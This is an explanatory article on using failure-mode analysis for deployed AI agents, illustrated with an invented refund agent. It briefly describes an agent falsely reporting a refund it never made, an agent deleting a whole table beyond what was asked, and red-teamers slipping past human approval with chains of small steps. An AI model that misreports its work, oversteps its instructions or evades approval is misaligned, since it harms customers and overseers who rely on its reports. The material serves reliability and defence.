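# Failure-mode analysis for deployed AI agents: silent failures, loud failures and who responds

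## Failure-mode analysis, AI agents, and silent and loud failures

Failure-mode analysis is a way to work out on paper how a system can go wrong. An analyst lists the system's parts or steps and the specific ways each can fail, then records what would follow from each failure, how someone would notice it and what they should do about it. The usual form is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which reliability engineers developed for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century. It is particularly useful to people who run AI agents, because an agent can fail at a step and still deliver something that looks like finished work.

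### What an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out when order 4417 will arrive and email the customer the date. The model can only produce text, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function (here an order lookup) and its arguments (the number 4417). The harness, the ordinary code around the model, picks out the request, runs the lookup and adds the result, "delivery Thursday", to the model's input. The model then writes a second tool call, for the email function, with a sentence giving Thursday as the delivery date. The harness sends the email and returns a confirmation, and the model ends with a message that the job is done. The trace is the ordered record of every step, tool call, result and message.

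Most of that machinery is conventional software. The database, the email service and the harness can each fail while the model works correctly.

### Cause, failure mode and effect

Now suppose the lookup returns an empty result, although order 4417 exists and is on a lorry. The empty result is the failure mode, one specific way a step can fail. The cause might be that the shop moved its recent orders to a new database and nobody updated the lookup. The effect is that the agent has no date and emails the customer that there is no such order, so the customer buys the item somewhere else.

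Failure modes are easy to confuse with their effects. "The agent sent a wrong email" is an effect, and a list of failures that stops there doesn't identify what to repair, because the same email could have different causes, such as a mistyped order number.

The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) gives the classic definitions. A failure mode is "the manner by which a failure is observed", and its cause is the defect or process that is the basic reason for the failure. Effects include the local effect on the item itself, the effect on the next level up, and the end effect on the whole system. The same event can be an effect at one level of analysis and a failure mode at another. An engineer who analyses only the lookup code would class the empty result as an effect of the stale database address, while one who analyses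 the whole agent would class it as a failure mode of the lookup step. The Department of Defense therefore has analysts set the lowest level of analysis in their ground rules before they start.

### The FMEA table and its history

The engineers' professional body dates the method, in IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, to the US military of the 1940s, and its first formal document to 1949. Not everyone tells it this way. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about both the year and the originator. Some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, by which time Ford and Toyota were already using it. The Department of Defense cancelled its 1980 standard in 1998 without a replacement, but it is still a convenient place to see what the table holds. The main columns, with entries for the shop's order lookup, look like this:

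| Column | What the analyst enters | Order lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Item and function | The part or step, and its job | Return the delivery date for an order number |
| Failure mode and causes | How it fails, and every probable reason | Empty result for a real order; orders moved to a new database |
| Phase | When in the operation it happens | First step, before the email |
| Effects | Local, next level up, end | No date; email denies the order exists; lost customer |
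| Detection method | How the operator finds out, or "none" | None until a customer complains |
| Compensating provisions | Design features or operator actions that limit the effect | None |
| Severity | The worst potential consequence | Every recent order affected |

Analysts tend to think of the obvious breakdown first, so the Department of Defense also says they must check whether each function could operate too early, fail to operate on time, work only intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce degraded output. Severity runs from category I, a failure that may cause death or the loss of the weapon system, to category IV, a failure that only requires unscheduled repair. The department excluded software from the standard's scope, so anyone who applies the method to an AI agent can't cite the standard as authority for doing so.

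Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a ranking. Each failure mode gets a place according to its severity and its probability combined. Where engineers have failure rates for their parts, they calculate a criticality number for each mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the fraction of its failures that occur in the mode under study, β is the probability that a failure in that mode leads to the loss in question, and t is the operating time. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, a fifth of its failures are in that mode, and each of those has an even chance of causing the loss, the number for a ten-hour mission is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.00001 × 10, or one in 100,000. Where no failure rates exist, analysts sort the modes into five bands instead. A "frequent" mode accounts for more than 0.20 of the item's overall probability of failure, and an "extremely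 unlikely" one for less than 0.001.

This product has no factor for detection, so two failure modes with the same severity and the same criticality number rank equally, even if one sets off an alarm at once and the other runs unnoticed for a month. The risk priority number, used in later practice, includes a detection score as a factor. The Department of Defense covered unnoticed failures with a separate rule. An analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system, but if the operator would get no indication of it, the analyst must also ask what a second failure would do on top of the first.

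### Loud and silent failures

A failure is loud to an observer if it gives that observer an explicit error signal, and silent if it doesn't, so that the work appears to have succeeded. Both terms require a named observer, which may be the agent itself (through what reaches the model's input), the monitoring system, or a person.

A failure can be visible to the model but not in the monitoring, or the reverse. Suppose a shop's order database is down, and the lookup function catches the error and returns "service unavailable" as an ordinary response. The model's input contains an explicit error, but the monitoring counts only failed requests, so it records a success. In another shop, the request times out and the monitoring logs the timeout, but the harness substitutes an empty list so the run can continue. An engineer at the dashboard can see that something broke, while the model receives what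 looks like a valid answer. In both shops, the customer may get a well-written email. It might be a fabricated success, in which the agent's output replaces the error with something plausible but false.

*Failure Atlas*, a July 2026 catalogue (Pandey and Singh, 2026), classifies failures as loud or silent by whether standard production monitoring detects them. It covers gateways, the software that routes requests between an application and several model providers. Loud failures there produce server errors, crashes, rejected requests or health-check timeouts. Silent failures return HTTP 200, the web's status code for a successful request, and pass every standard health check, but the content is wrong.

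One of Pandey and Singh's cases came from their own stress tests against a simulated provider. The gateway kept a shared store of conversation histories. With five simultaneous sessions, conversations carried over almost perfectly when the gateway switched providers. With 100, the carry-over rate fell to about 28 per cent, because parallel requests were overwriting one another and the fallback model received fragments of other people's conversations. Every request returned HTTP 200, so they found the fault only because they were also scoring whether conversations stayed coherent.

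Another case shows that a silent fault can later become loud. A gateway gave every tool call in a batch the same index number, so the receiving program joined the arguments of separate calls into one invalid string and saved it in the conversation history without raising an error. When the program sent the history back on the next turn, a parsing error appeared, which led the developers to look for a network problem. They found the real cause when one of them read the raw data by hand. Pandey and Singh class this fault as silent, which correctly describes what monitoring showed when it occurred, but not the loud and misleading error a turn later.

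They also argue that issue trackers under-record silent failures, because monitoring catches the loud ones, which engineers then report and fix, while nothing prompts anyone to file the rest. This is plausible and would matter a good deal to anyone who builds a failure table from past bug reports, but they have not measured it. Their catalogue has five entries, all from gateways, and two of them are silent. This split cannot show whether silent failures are uncommon or just unfiled.

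Their further claim, that detectability almost entirely determines severity, is harder to accept. One of the loud failures they list is a counter that does not come back down after provider errors, until the gateway refuses every request made with a given access key. That failure is both severe and obvious. Keeping severity and detection in separate columns, as FMEA does, seems safer.

### The distinction before AI

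Maintenance engineers made much the same distinction decades earlier. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) described United Airlines' methods for the Department of Defense and defined failures from the flight crew's point of view. The crew will notice the failure of an evident function during normal duties, but not the failure of a hidden function. For example, an engine's fire detector runs whenever the engine does, but the crew sees no change in the cockpit if it stops sensing. The fire extinguisher is idle until a fire breaks out, so the crew doesn't learn whether it works until then.

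On their account, an observer in the right place to detect a failure also needs a standard for recognising it as one. A crew may see erratic readings and report a failed engine when a mechanic would find a failed instrument. Conversely, the crew might well understand what loose turbine blades mean, but the engine runs normally and they have no way to see the blades. A person reading an agent's polished email is often like the crew with the erratic readings, because they can see the output but have nothing to compare it with.

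Nowlan and Heap argue that a hidden failure matters because it leaves a system exposed to a second failure. For example, two items might each have a 0.99 chance of surviving a flight. If both work at take-off, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance is 1 in 100. Nowlan and Heap also hold that a hidden failure cannot directly affect safety, because a direct effect would make the failure evident to the crew.

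This last point does not carry over to agents. A flight crew is aboard the aircraft it monitors, so anything that harms the flight also affects the crew. The shop's false email harms a customer who is not monitoring the system, and it does so the first time, without a second failure. An analyst who modeled silent failures on aviation's hidden failures would rate the silent ones too low.

In functional safety, the engineering of protective systems, the observer is a machine. A dangerous failure is one that stops the system from performing its safety function. Engineers call it detected if the system's own diagnostics identify it and undetected if they do not, as in The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*. They use this distinction to calculate the safe failure fraction, for which the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur has a glossary entry. It is the share of a device's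 random hardware failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected by a diagnostic test. If 60 per cent of the failures are safe, 30 per cent dangerous and detected, and 10 per cent dangerous and undetected, the fraction is 90 per cent.

The closest analogue to silent agent failure comes from cloud computing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application using a system detects a problem, but the system's own failure detector reports that the system is healthy. If both report a problem, the system has crashed or is about to get help. If only the detector does, engineers have an early warning.

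In a simple version, a server stops handling requests but keeps sending its heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running. In one kind of incident at Azure, virtual machines lost their network connection, for instance through a driver bug. Their heartbeats travelled over a local channel that did not use the broken network, so the manager monitoring the machines kept recording them as healthy. Nothing triggered a repair until a user reported the problem.

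Spare equipment does not necessarily help. Traffic takes another path when a network switch crashes, but the routing protocol usually leaves a switch in use if it drops packets at random. Huang and colleagues calculate how likely a request is to cross a particular switch when it fans out to many servers. With n core switches and m servers to contact, the chance is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. For four switches and ten servers that is about 94 per cent, so one bad switch delays nearly every request, and each added switch is another that could go bad. They say, from experience at Azure, that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. The idea has lasted, and Li and Huang (2024) presented further cases from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*.

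Huang and colleagues also separate the observer, which gathers information about the system's health, from the reactor, which acts on it. At Azure, a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine, and the detector might then attribute the crash to the computing subsystem. Teams responsible for different subsystems blamed each other because none had clear evidence of the cause. For an agent, the reactor is often a person. A response owner is the named person or role that must act on a given failure and has the authority to do so, for instance by stopping the agent or correcting what it sent. Someone who receives the alert but lacks that authority is only an observer.

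## Building a failure-mode table for an agent

An analyst has to decide what counts as part of the system before listing any failures. Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent looks up the customer's order through the orders API (the interface other programs use to query the shop's order records), searches the refund policy, pays through an outside payment service and writes to the customer. A member of staff must approve any refund above £200. Every night an ordinary program, the reconciliation job, compares the payments that left the shop's account with the refunds the agent reported, and emails the accounts team if they don't match.

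It seems better to draw the boundary around everything the result depends on, plus everything the shop relies on to discover that a result is wrong. That includes the model, the harness and the tools, as well as the reconciliation job that finds wrong payments. The job is easy to leave out because it contains no AI and never appears in the agent's trace. The payment company's own servers can stay outside the boundary. The analyst treats the whole service as one item that can answer correctly, answer wrongly or not answer.

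### Steps and their functions

Next, the analyst writes down what each step is for, in words that make a wrong result count as a failure. "Search the refund policy" is too weak, because a search that returns last year's rules has done exactly that. "Return the refund rules in force today" is better. For the shop's agent the list might look like this:

| Step | Function | Some ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
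| Planning | Choose steps that settle the request, in a safe order | Pays before checking the policy |
| Tool call | Send the right request and bring back a true result | Error; no answer; an answer to a different question |
| Retrieval | Return the refund rules in force today | Finds old rules, or another country's |
| Memory | Keep the facts of this customer's case | Loses the fact that a refund has already gone out |
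| Handoff | Give the next agent or person what they need to continue | Leaves out the reason for the request |
| Fallback | Do something safe when another step fails | Repeats a payment; substitutes an empty result |
| Final message | Tell the customer what happened | Describes an action that never took place |
| Human approval | Get an informed decision before any refund above £200 | Request omits the amount; nobody answers; staff approve without reading |

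The US Department of Defense's old prompts for identifying failure modes still work for agents. For example, an agent operates too early if it sends a payment before approval, and it fails to stop if it pays twice.

The analyst then fills in the rest of the row for each failure mode, starting with its cause and its immediate and final effects. The error signal has to be specific and reach an observer, as an error message or an alert would. "The email would look odd" doesn't qualify, since nobody at the shop has a reason to read it. The last entries are which observers get the signal and which don't, the response, and the response owner.

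A language model can draft some of the table. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of tools for this work, reports that language models speed up the writing and suggest failures the team hadn't considered. But the models score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, and people have to validate the output.

### Six failures of the refund agent

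These six rows, also invented, start with causes and effects:

| Failure mode | Cause | Immediate effect | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service is down | Outage at the payment company | Payment call returns an error | Refund arrives late |
| Orders API ignores the customer filter | An update renamed the filter, and the API skips names it doesn't recognise | Agent receives every customer's recent orders and picks the wrong one | Customer gets the wrong amount, for someone else's order |
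| Policy text is outdated | Shop extended the refund period from 14 to 30 days, and nobody replaced the old text | Agent applies the 14-day rule | Customers miss out on refunds the shop owes them |
| Agent pays a second time after a timeout | Confirmation of the first payment got lost, and nothing marks the retry as a repeat | Two payments leave the account | Shop loses the price of the order |
| Agent reports a refund that never happened | Model writes the message without a completed payment | Customer reads that the money is coming | Customer goes unpaid |
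| Nightly reconciliation job never runs | Its password expired | No comparison takes place | Wrong and missing payments pile up |

The other half of the table covers who finds out and what they should do. "Staff" here means the accounts team.

| Failure mode | Error signal | Loud to | Silent to | Response | Scores | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service is down | Error message; count of failed requests | Agent, monitoring | Customer | Hold the refund, tell the customer, try later | | |
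| Orders API ignores the customer filter | None | Nobody | Agent, monitoring, staff | Check the customer number on every order returned, and stop if one differs | | |
| Policy text is outdated | None | Nobody | Agent, monitoring, staff | Replace the text; reopen refused requests | | |
| Agent pays a second time after a timeout | Mismatch in the nightly report | Staff, next morning | Agent, monitoring | Recover the money; give each refund a unique key so the payment service rejects repeats | | |
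| Agent reports a refund that never happened | Mismatch in the nightly report | Staff, next morning | Agent, monitoring, customer | Pay the refund; require a payment reference before any message goes out | | |
| Nightly reconciliation job never runs | None | Nobody | Monitoring, staff | Run the missed comparisons; have the job report daily, and raise an alarm if no report comes | | |

The score and owner columns are blank because both need decisions that the shop has yet to make.

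The second payment is the hardest row to label. The payment service sends the money, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees a timeout, which looks the same whether or not the money moved. The agent tries again, which would be sensible after a failed lookup, and the customer receives £60 twice. This failure is silent because nobody learns of the extra payment until the morning. A hurried analyst might mark it as loud because the agent and the monitoring both received an error signal, but that signal was only about the slow reply.

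The false report of a refund is also easy to mislabel. An engineer who opened the trace would see no successful payment call. But a missing confirmation isn't an explicit error, so nothing prompts anyone to open the trace.

The nightly job can't detect the outdated policy. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 20 and the agent refuses under the old rule. No payment leaves the account and the agent reports none, so the two records agree.

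If the job stops running, the accounts team gets no email, just as on a night without mismatches. The second payment and the missing refund are then silent failures until the job runs again. The analyst should note this in both rows. The Department of Defense's rule for unnoticed failures leads to the same entry.

### Where the rows come from

Analysts can get more rows from published lists. One is *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025 by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe it as a failure mode and effects analysis of existing and expected agents. They interviewed outside developers, reviewed code and designs, and tested systems by trying to make them fail.

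The result is 27 failure modes, sorted into safety and security and, separately, into those unique to agents and those shared with other AI systems. Each mode has a description and a sample scenario. Some scenarios transfer directly to the refund agent. In one, an approval request asks whether the agent may send an email but doesn't give the recipients or the contents, so the user approves without knowing that a sensitive document is attached. For the shop, the equivalent is an approval request that omits the refund amount. In another scenario, a user discussing a single database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

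The security half mostly assumes an attacker. It has no row for a tool outage, an ignored filter, a duplicate payment or a scheduled job that never runs, and the entries don't give an error signal, a rating or an owner. The team also left out the ordinary failures of language models unless agents make them worse. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after a year of tests on deployed agents, and all seven concern attacks or information that helps attackers. The tests also disproved some of the original predictions. Microsoft describes the new version as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and that description fits both versions.

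The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) comes from records of what agents did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began without a list of categories. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems in which several agents work together, each trace averaging more than 15,000 lines, and noted every kind of failure until new traces stopped producing new kinds. Three annotators then labelled samples independently and revised the definitions until they agreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They ended up with 14 modes in three categories:

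| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task specification; disobeys its role; repeats steps; loses conversation history; doesn't recognise that the task is complete |
| Misalignment between agents | Resets the conversation; fails to ask for clarification; drifts from the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stops too early; verifies nothing or only part; verifies incorrectly |

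In one trace, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and the two repeatedly failed to log in. In another system, the product officer agent ended conversations without the chief executive agent's consent. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow to give the chief executive agent the last word, and the system's success rate rose by 9.4 per cent. That's a decent argument for naming the failure mode precisely, because the fix was a rule about who may end the conversation and didn't require a better model.

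The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven systems, and a language model labelled most of them. When checked against human labels, the model had found 77 per cent of the marked failures, and 83 per cent of the labels it gave were right. Repeated steps were the most common mode in the design category, at 15.7 per cent. Copying such figures into a table as failure rates would be a mistake, because the tasks were coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models are mostly from 2024 or earlier. *Maat* (2026), which maps its own checks onto MAST, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because they have changed between revisions.

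A common failure mode may do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to the traces of its own investigation agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs but also in 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and only 14 per cent of successful ones. Two other models showed a similar gap for incorrect verification.

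MAST is less informative about agents that belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from agents with a common coordinator and workspace. Separate agents with private records can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, for instance when one never discovers that another has the capability it needs. MAST's annotations give a failure mode and a reason for the label, but nothing for the error-signal column. An analyst should probably assume at first that there is no signal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error, and that language models asked to name the cause disagree with one another.

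For a single agent with tools, there is a smaller trace study from December 2025. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models on ten tasks. The tasks involved creating files, extracting lines of text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Four patterns recurred:

- The agent acts before looking, for instance by guessing the column names in a database instead of inspecting them.
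- It replaces something missing with something plausible.
- Irrelevant data leads it astray.
- Its execution breaks down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless loops.

The substitution pattern adds an easily overlooked row to the refund table. If a customer mistypes an order number, the agent may find a similar order and refund that one. However, Roig's tasks ran in a sandbox with no customers or money, and all three models had extended reasoning switched off. The patterns can help an analyst identify possible failures, but they don't show how often a current agent would fail this way.

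These lists would have supplied at most two of the six refund rows. Microsoft's entry on hallucination covers the refund that never happened, and MAST's missing verification more or less covers it too. The "repeated steps" category loosely fits the second payment. Someone who knows the shop's software, including its nightly job, would have to supply the other four.

### Proposals and actual use

Researchers were adapting FMEA to AI before tool-using agents became common. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposed a framework for companies to audit their own algorithms, using FMEA among other engineering methods. At the time, outside investigators were auditing systems already in use. The paper is now mainly of historical interest for agents, though the idea of doing the analysis inside the company has lasted.

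*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends that project managers use the method to find ethical risks in AI systems early. It warns that the analysis is limited by the team's expertise and can miss complex failures of the system as a whole. The page lists the US military, Ford and Toyota under "known uses", but gives no example of FMEA being applied to AI.

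The most detailed version so far is the "AI-FMEA" that Pan, Hong and Xie set out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026). It covers 12 failure modes at four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, its conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. For each mode, it lists typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls. The cause and signal columns are useful because neither Microsoft's list nor MAST has them. AI-FMEA has no columns for effects, ratings or owners.

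Their row for tool failures shows how a ready-made table can mislead. It lists timeouts and API changes among the causes, and a spike in tool errors and longer runs as the signals. That fits the payment outage. But when an API change makes the orders API ignore a filter, the API returns no errors and the run takes no longer than usual. An engineer who copied the row and installed the suggested monitoring would miss this failure.

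Pan and colleagues illustrate their wider programme with self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of vehicle perception, none of which is a language-model agent. They say that field records good enough to estimate agents' failure rates don't yet exist.

FMEA can also sort failures after they happen. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses its severity classes to decide which monitoring alerts a person should see. The paper tests this on 220 runs of an early-stage auditing agent with synthetic documents and known defects. Fixed rules sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people. Errors planted in the documents made no visible difference to the results, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together hid their effect. The paper reports no production data.

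Microsoft's analysis is the clearest case of documented use because a team carried it out on real agents, but its published result is a taxonomy. None of these works includes a completed table for a deployed agent alongside the failures that later occurred.

### When every part works

The second drawback CSIRO lists is the main objection to the method. A table considers one failure at a time, but harm can come from interactions among parts that all work as their designers intended. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives this as a general reason why checking each component can't replace checking the system.

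Some of the examples are weaker than they seem. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, "even though no individual component appears to have failed". But the table already has a row for this kind of failure, the one for the refund agent's outdated policy. If retrieval is supposed to return the current procedure, then retrieval failed. Much of the objection is about functions that analysts defined too loosely.

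Other cases are harder to answer that way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents that estimate probabilities together. In one case, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence and the last one gave a confident figure, although nobody had checked whether the first had found any real evidence. In a third, the group settled near a midpoint because it sought consensus, which didn't fit any single MAST mode. An analyst could enter "group suppresses a correct minority" as a failure of the whole group, but wouldn't think of it by going through the agents one by one.

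The refund agent can fail like this too. Suppose a customer returns three items from one order, at £150 each. The orders API lists items separately, so the agent makes three refunds. The approval rule checks each payment separately and allows it because it is below £200, so the agent refunds £450 without anyone's approval, even though every part meets its specification. The function in the table is to get a decision before any refund above £200. "Refund" could mean a single payment or the total for an order, and the analyst may never notice the ambiguity. Microsoft's testers got past human approval in a similar way on real agents, using chains of small steps that didn't individually seem to need review.

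Safety engineers have other methods for such cases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies FMEA as a forward method, which starts from a part and traces what its failure would lead to. An event tree also runs forward, but from a single event through the success or failure of each safeguard. A fault tree runs backward from one unwanted outcome. The analyst works out which combinations of events would produce it, joining them with AND where all must happen and OR where any one is enough. The paper's applications to AI are illustrations, such as a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election.

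For the shop, the outcome at the top of the tree might be a second payment that nobody notices by the next morning. It requires a lost confirmation AND a retry that pays again AND no report to the accounts team. This is a minimal cut set, the smallest combination that produces the outcome, and preventing any one of the three events is enough to block it. The tree also allows a calculation, if the events are independent:

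P(unnoticed second payment) = P(confirmation lost) × P(retry pays again) × P(no report)

If one confirmation in 1,000 gets lost, every retry pays again because refunds have no unique key, and the job that catches second payments is down 2 per cent of the time, the chance of an unnoticed second payment is 0.001 × 1 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 refunds. At 500 refunds a day, that is one every 100 days on average, but one every two days while the job is down. The failure table doesn't show this difference because it lists each failure in a separate row.

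The shop needs a new tree for every outcome it cares about, and its estimates may be guesses. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. If an overloaded server both loses confirmations and stops the nightly job, the true figure is higher than the product. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents for this reason, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

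Fault trees are good at combinations of failures, but the three £150 refunds involve no failure at all. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, is a better fit. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the steps, which for the shop would go roughly as follows:

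1. Define the losses and hazards. The shop loses money it doesn't owe if a payment goes out without proper authority.
2. Draw the control loops. Staff control the agent through approvals, the agent controls the payment service through its calls, and confirmations and the nightly report come back as feedback.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each command, ask whether harm follows if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long.
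4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through missing or misleading feedback.

At the third step, the analyst has to consider a "pay" command issued when the whole order needed approval and didn't get it. At the fourth step, the analyst looks for explanations, such as the split refund. The analyst may also find the second payment, a command repeated because feedback was missing. STPA doesn't guarantee finding either failure, but it does require someone to ask about the state of the whole order when a payment goes out.

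*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool in which a language model helps write safety analyses. The controllers included the model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases reports, and the engineer on call. The hazards identified included an unlogged model call and a report emailed while validation errors were still open. The second resembles a refund message sent before the payment has succeeded. Each hazard became a constraint on the design. The people who built the tool also did the analysis.

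STPA takes more work than an FMEA table, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes that work, rather than the method's value, as "the binding constraint". The *LLM-Integrated Framework* says the required documents are a lot for a team to produce and maintain even for a system with five components, about the size of the refund agent. Neither paper compares STPA with an FMEA table on the same agent, so it's unclear how many more failures STPA would find. A sensible compromise for the shop would be to keep the table for the whole system and do the control-loop analysis only for payments and approvals, where a wrong action costs money at once.

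## Rating failures and deciding which need a person

A finished failure table can have hundreds of rows, so the people who run an agent need to know which failures to fix first and, once the agent is live, which alerts are worth interrupting someone for. FMEA traditionally gives every row a score.

### The risk priority number

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of three ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 10:

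RPN = S × O × D

S (severity) is how bad the effect is, and O (occurrence) is how often the cause arises. D is detection, and a higher score means worse detection. A 1 means existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure before it does harm, and a 10 means nothing will. The RPN therefore lies between 1 and 1,000.

The shop with the refund agent could rate the ignored customer filter at S = 7, because customers get the wrong money, and O = 3, because the orders API rarely changes. D might be 2 with a check on the customer number and 9 without one, which would make the RPN 42 or 189. The older criticality number would be the same in both cases, so the RPN is more useful to anyone worried about silent failures.

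### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The ratings are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings counts it as twice as bad anyway. Moving any rating from 1 to 2 also doubles the calculated risk, while moving it from 9 to 10 raises the risk by 11 per cent, regardless of how the scale describes those levels.

A catastrophic failure that is rare and usually caught might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate fault might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team working from the highest score down reaches the moderate fault first and may run out of time before it gets to the catastrophic one.

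Equal scores can be just as misleading, as Barsalou (2022) points out in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. A failure rated 10, 5 and 2 threatens someone's life but has good checks against it. It scores 100, the same as a failure rated 2, 5 and 10, which customers would barely notice and which has poor detection or none. The thousand possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, with large gaps between some of them. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900.

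Some customers in manufacturing set a threshold and require their suppliers to act on every row that scores above it. Barsalou advises against this. A team whose row scores just above the threshold has a reason to lower one of the ratings by a point. With an agent, the detection rating is probably the easiest to lower, since often nobody has tested whether the check works.

Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule that partly solved this problem. It put any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone", where it needed attention whatever its RPN. A catastrophic failure with an RPN of 40 would therefore still get attention, but the rule doesn't help rank failures with lower severities.

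### Action Priority

In June 2019, the US Automotive Industry Action Group announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, that replaces the RPN with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). Until then, suppliers had used different rating tables for American and German customers, which caused some confusion, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced Action Priority, though Barsalou notes that it still lets users choose the RPN.

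The analyst looks up the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in that order and reads off a priority of High, Medium or Low, without multiplying the ratings. If the priority is High, the team must either improve prevention or detection, or document why the existing controls are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, further action is optional. In the handbook, these labels indicate how urgent it is to act, not how large the risk is.

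These examples use the version of the table that Barsalou prints:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored filter, with a check | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 | Low |
| Ignored filter, without a check | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 | Medium |
| Threat to life, fairly common, easy to notice | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| Moderate fault, rare, very hard to notice | 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
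| Catastrophe, rare, easy to notice | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
| Catastrophe, rare, hard to notice | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 | High |
| Moderate fault, middling ratings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Low |

The two rows with an RPN of 100 now get different priorities, as the handbook's designers intended. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022) calculated in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* that a failure with an RPN as low as 54 can get a High priority, and one with an RPN as high as 210 can get a Low priority.

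But Action Priority rates both the rare catastrophe and the moderate fault Low, so it does not put the catastrophe first either. The handbook recommends that managers review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 if the priority is High or Medium. Panyukov and colleagues explain that at Low, the company may record that no further action is required. For rare catastrophes, the new method seems laxer than the old legal-zone rule.

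That Low depends entirely on the detection rating (D). Panyukov and colleagues calculate that detection counts for about a quarter as much as severity when averaged over the whole table, but it alone sets the priority of a rare catastrophe. At a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, a D of 4 or less gives Low, 5 or 6 gives Medium, and 7 or more gives High. Suppose a company rates a ruinous payment at D = 2 because a member of staff approves every large payment, but the staff have stopped reading the requests. The true rating might be 8, which would put the row at the top of the list. It would make sense to test the detection ratings on the most severe rows first.

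An occurrence rating of 1 has an even larger effect, because it makes the priority Low whatever the severity and detection ratings are, even if both are 10. The operator of a new agent will seldom have good grounds for a 1, whereas a car maker may if the design physically rules out the cause.

In Barsalou's simulation, the new method reduced the number of failures needing action only if Medium priorities were left out. He generated 10,000 sets of ratings in which every value from 1 to 10 was equally common. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, the threshold for action he adopted only for the study, while 3,199 had a High priority. The High and Medium sets together came to about the same number as the RPN threshold selected. The two methods also selected different failures. There were 249 High-priority sets with an RPN below 100, and 625 Low-priority sets with an RPN of 100 or more.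 Ratings in real tables aren't spread evenly, so these proportions will not carry over to an actual agent.

The 2019 handbook also added a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, and SAE International's version includes rating criteria for frequency and monitoring. This analysis is probably the part of the car industry's method that best fits a deployed agent, since it deals with faults that arise while the product is in use.

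### Estimating the loss

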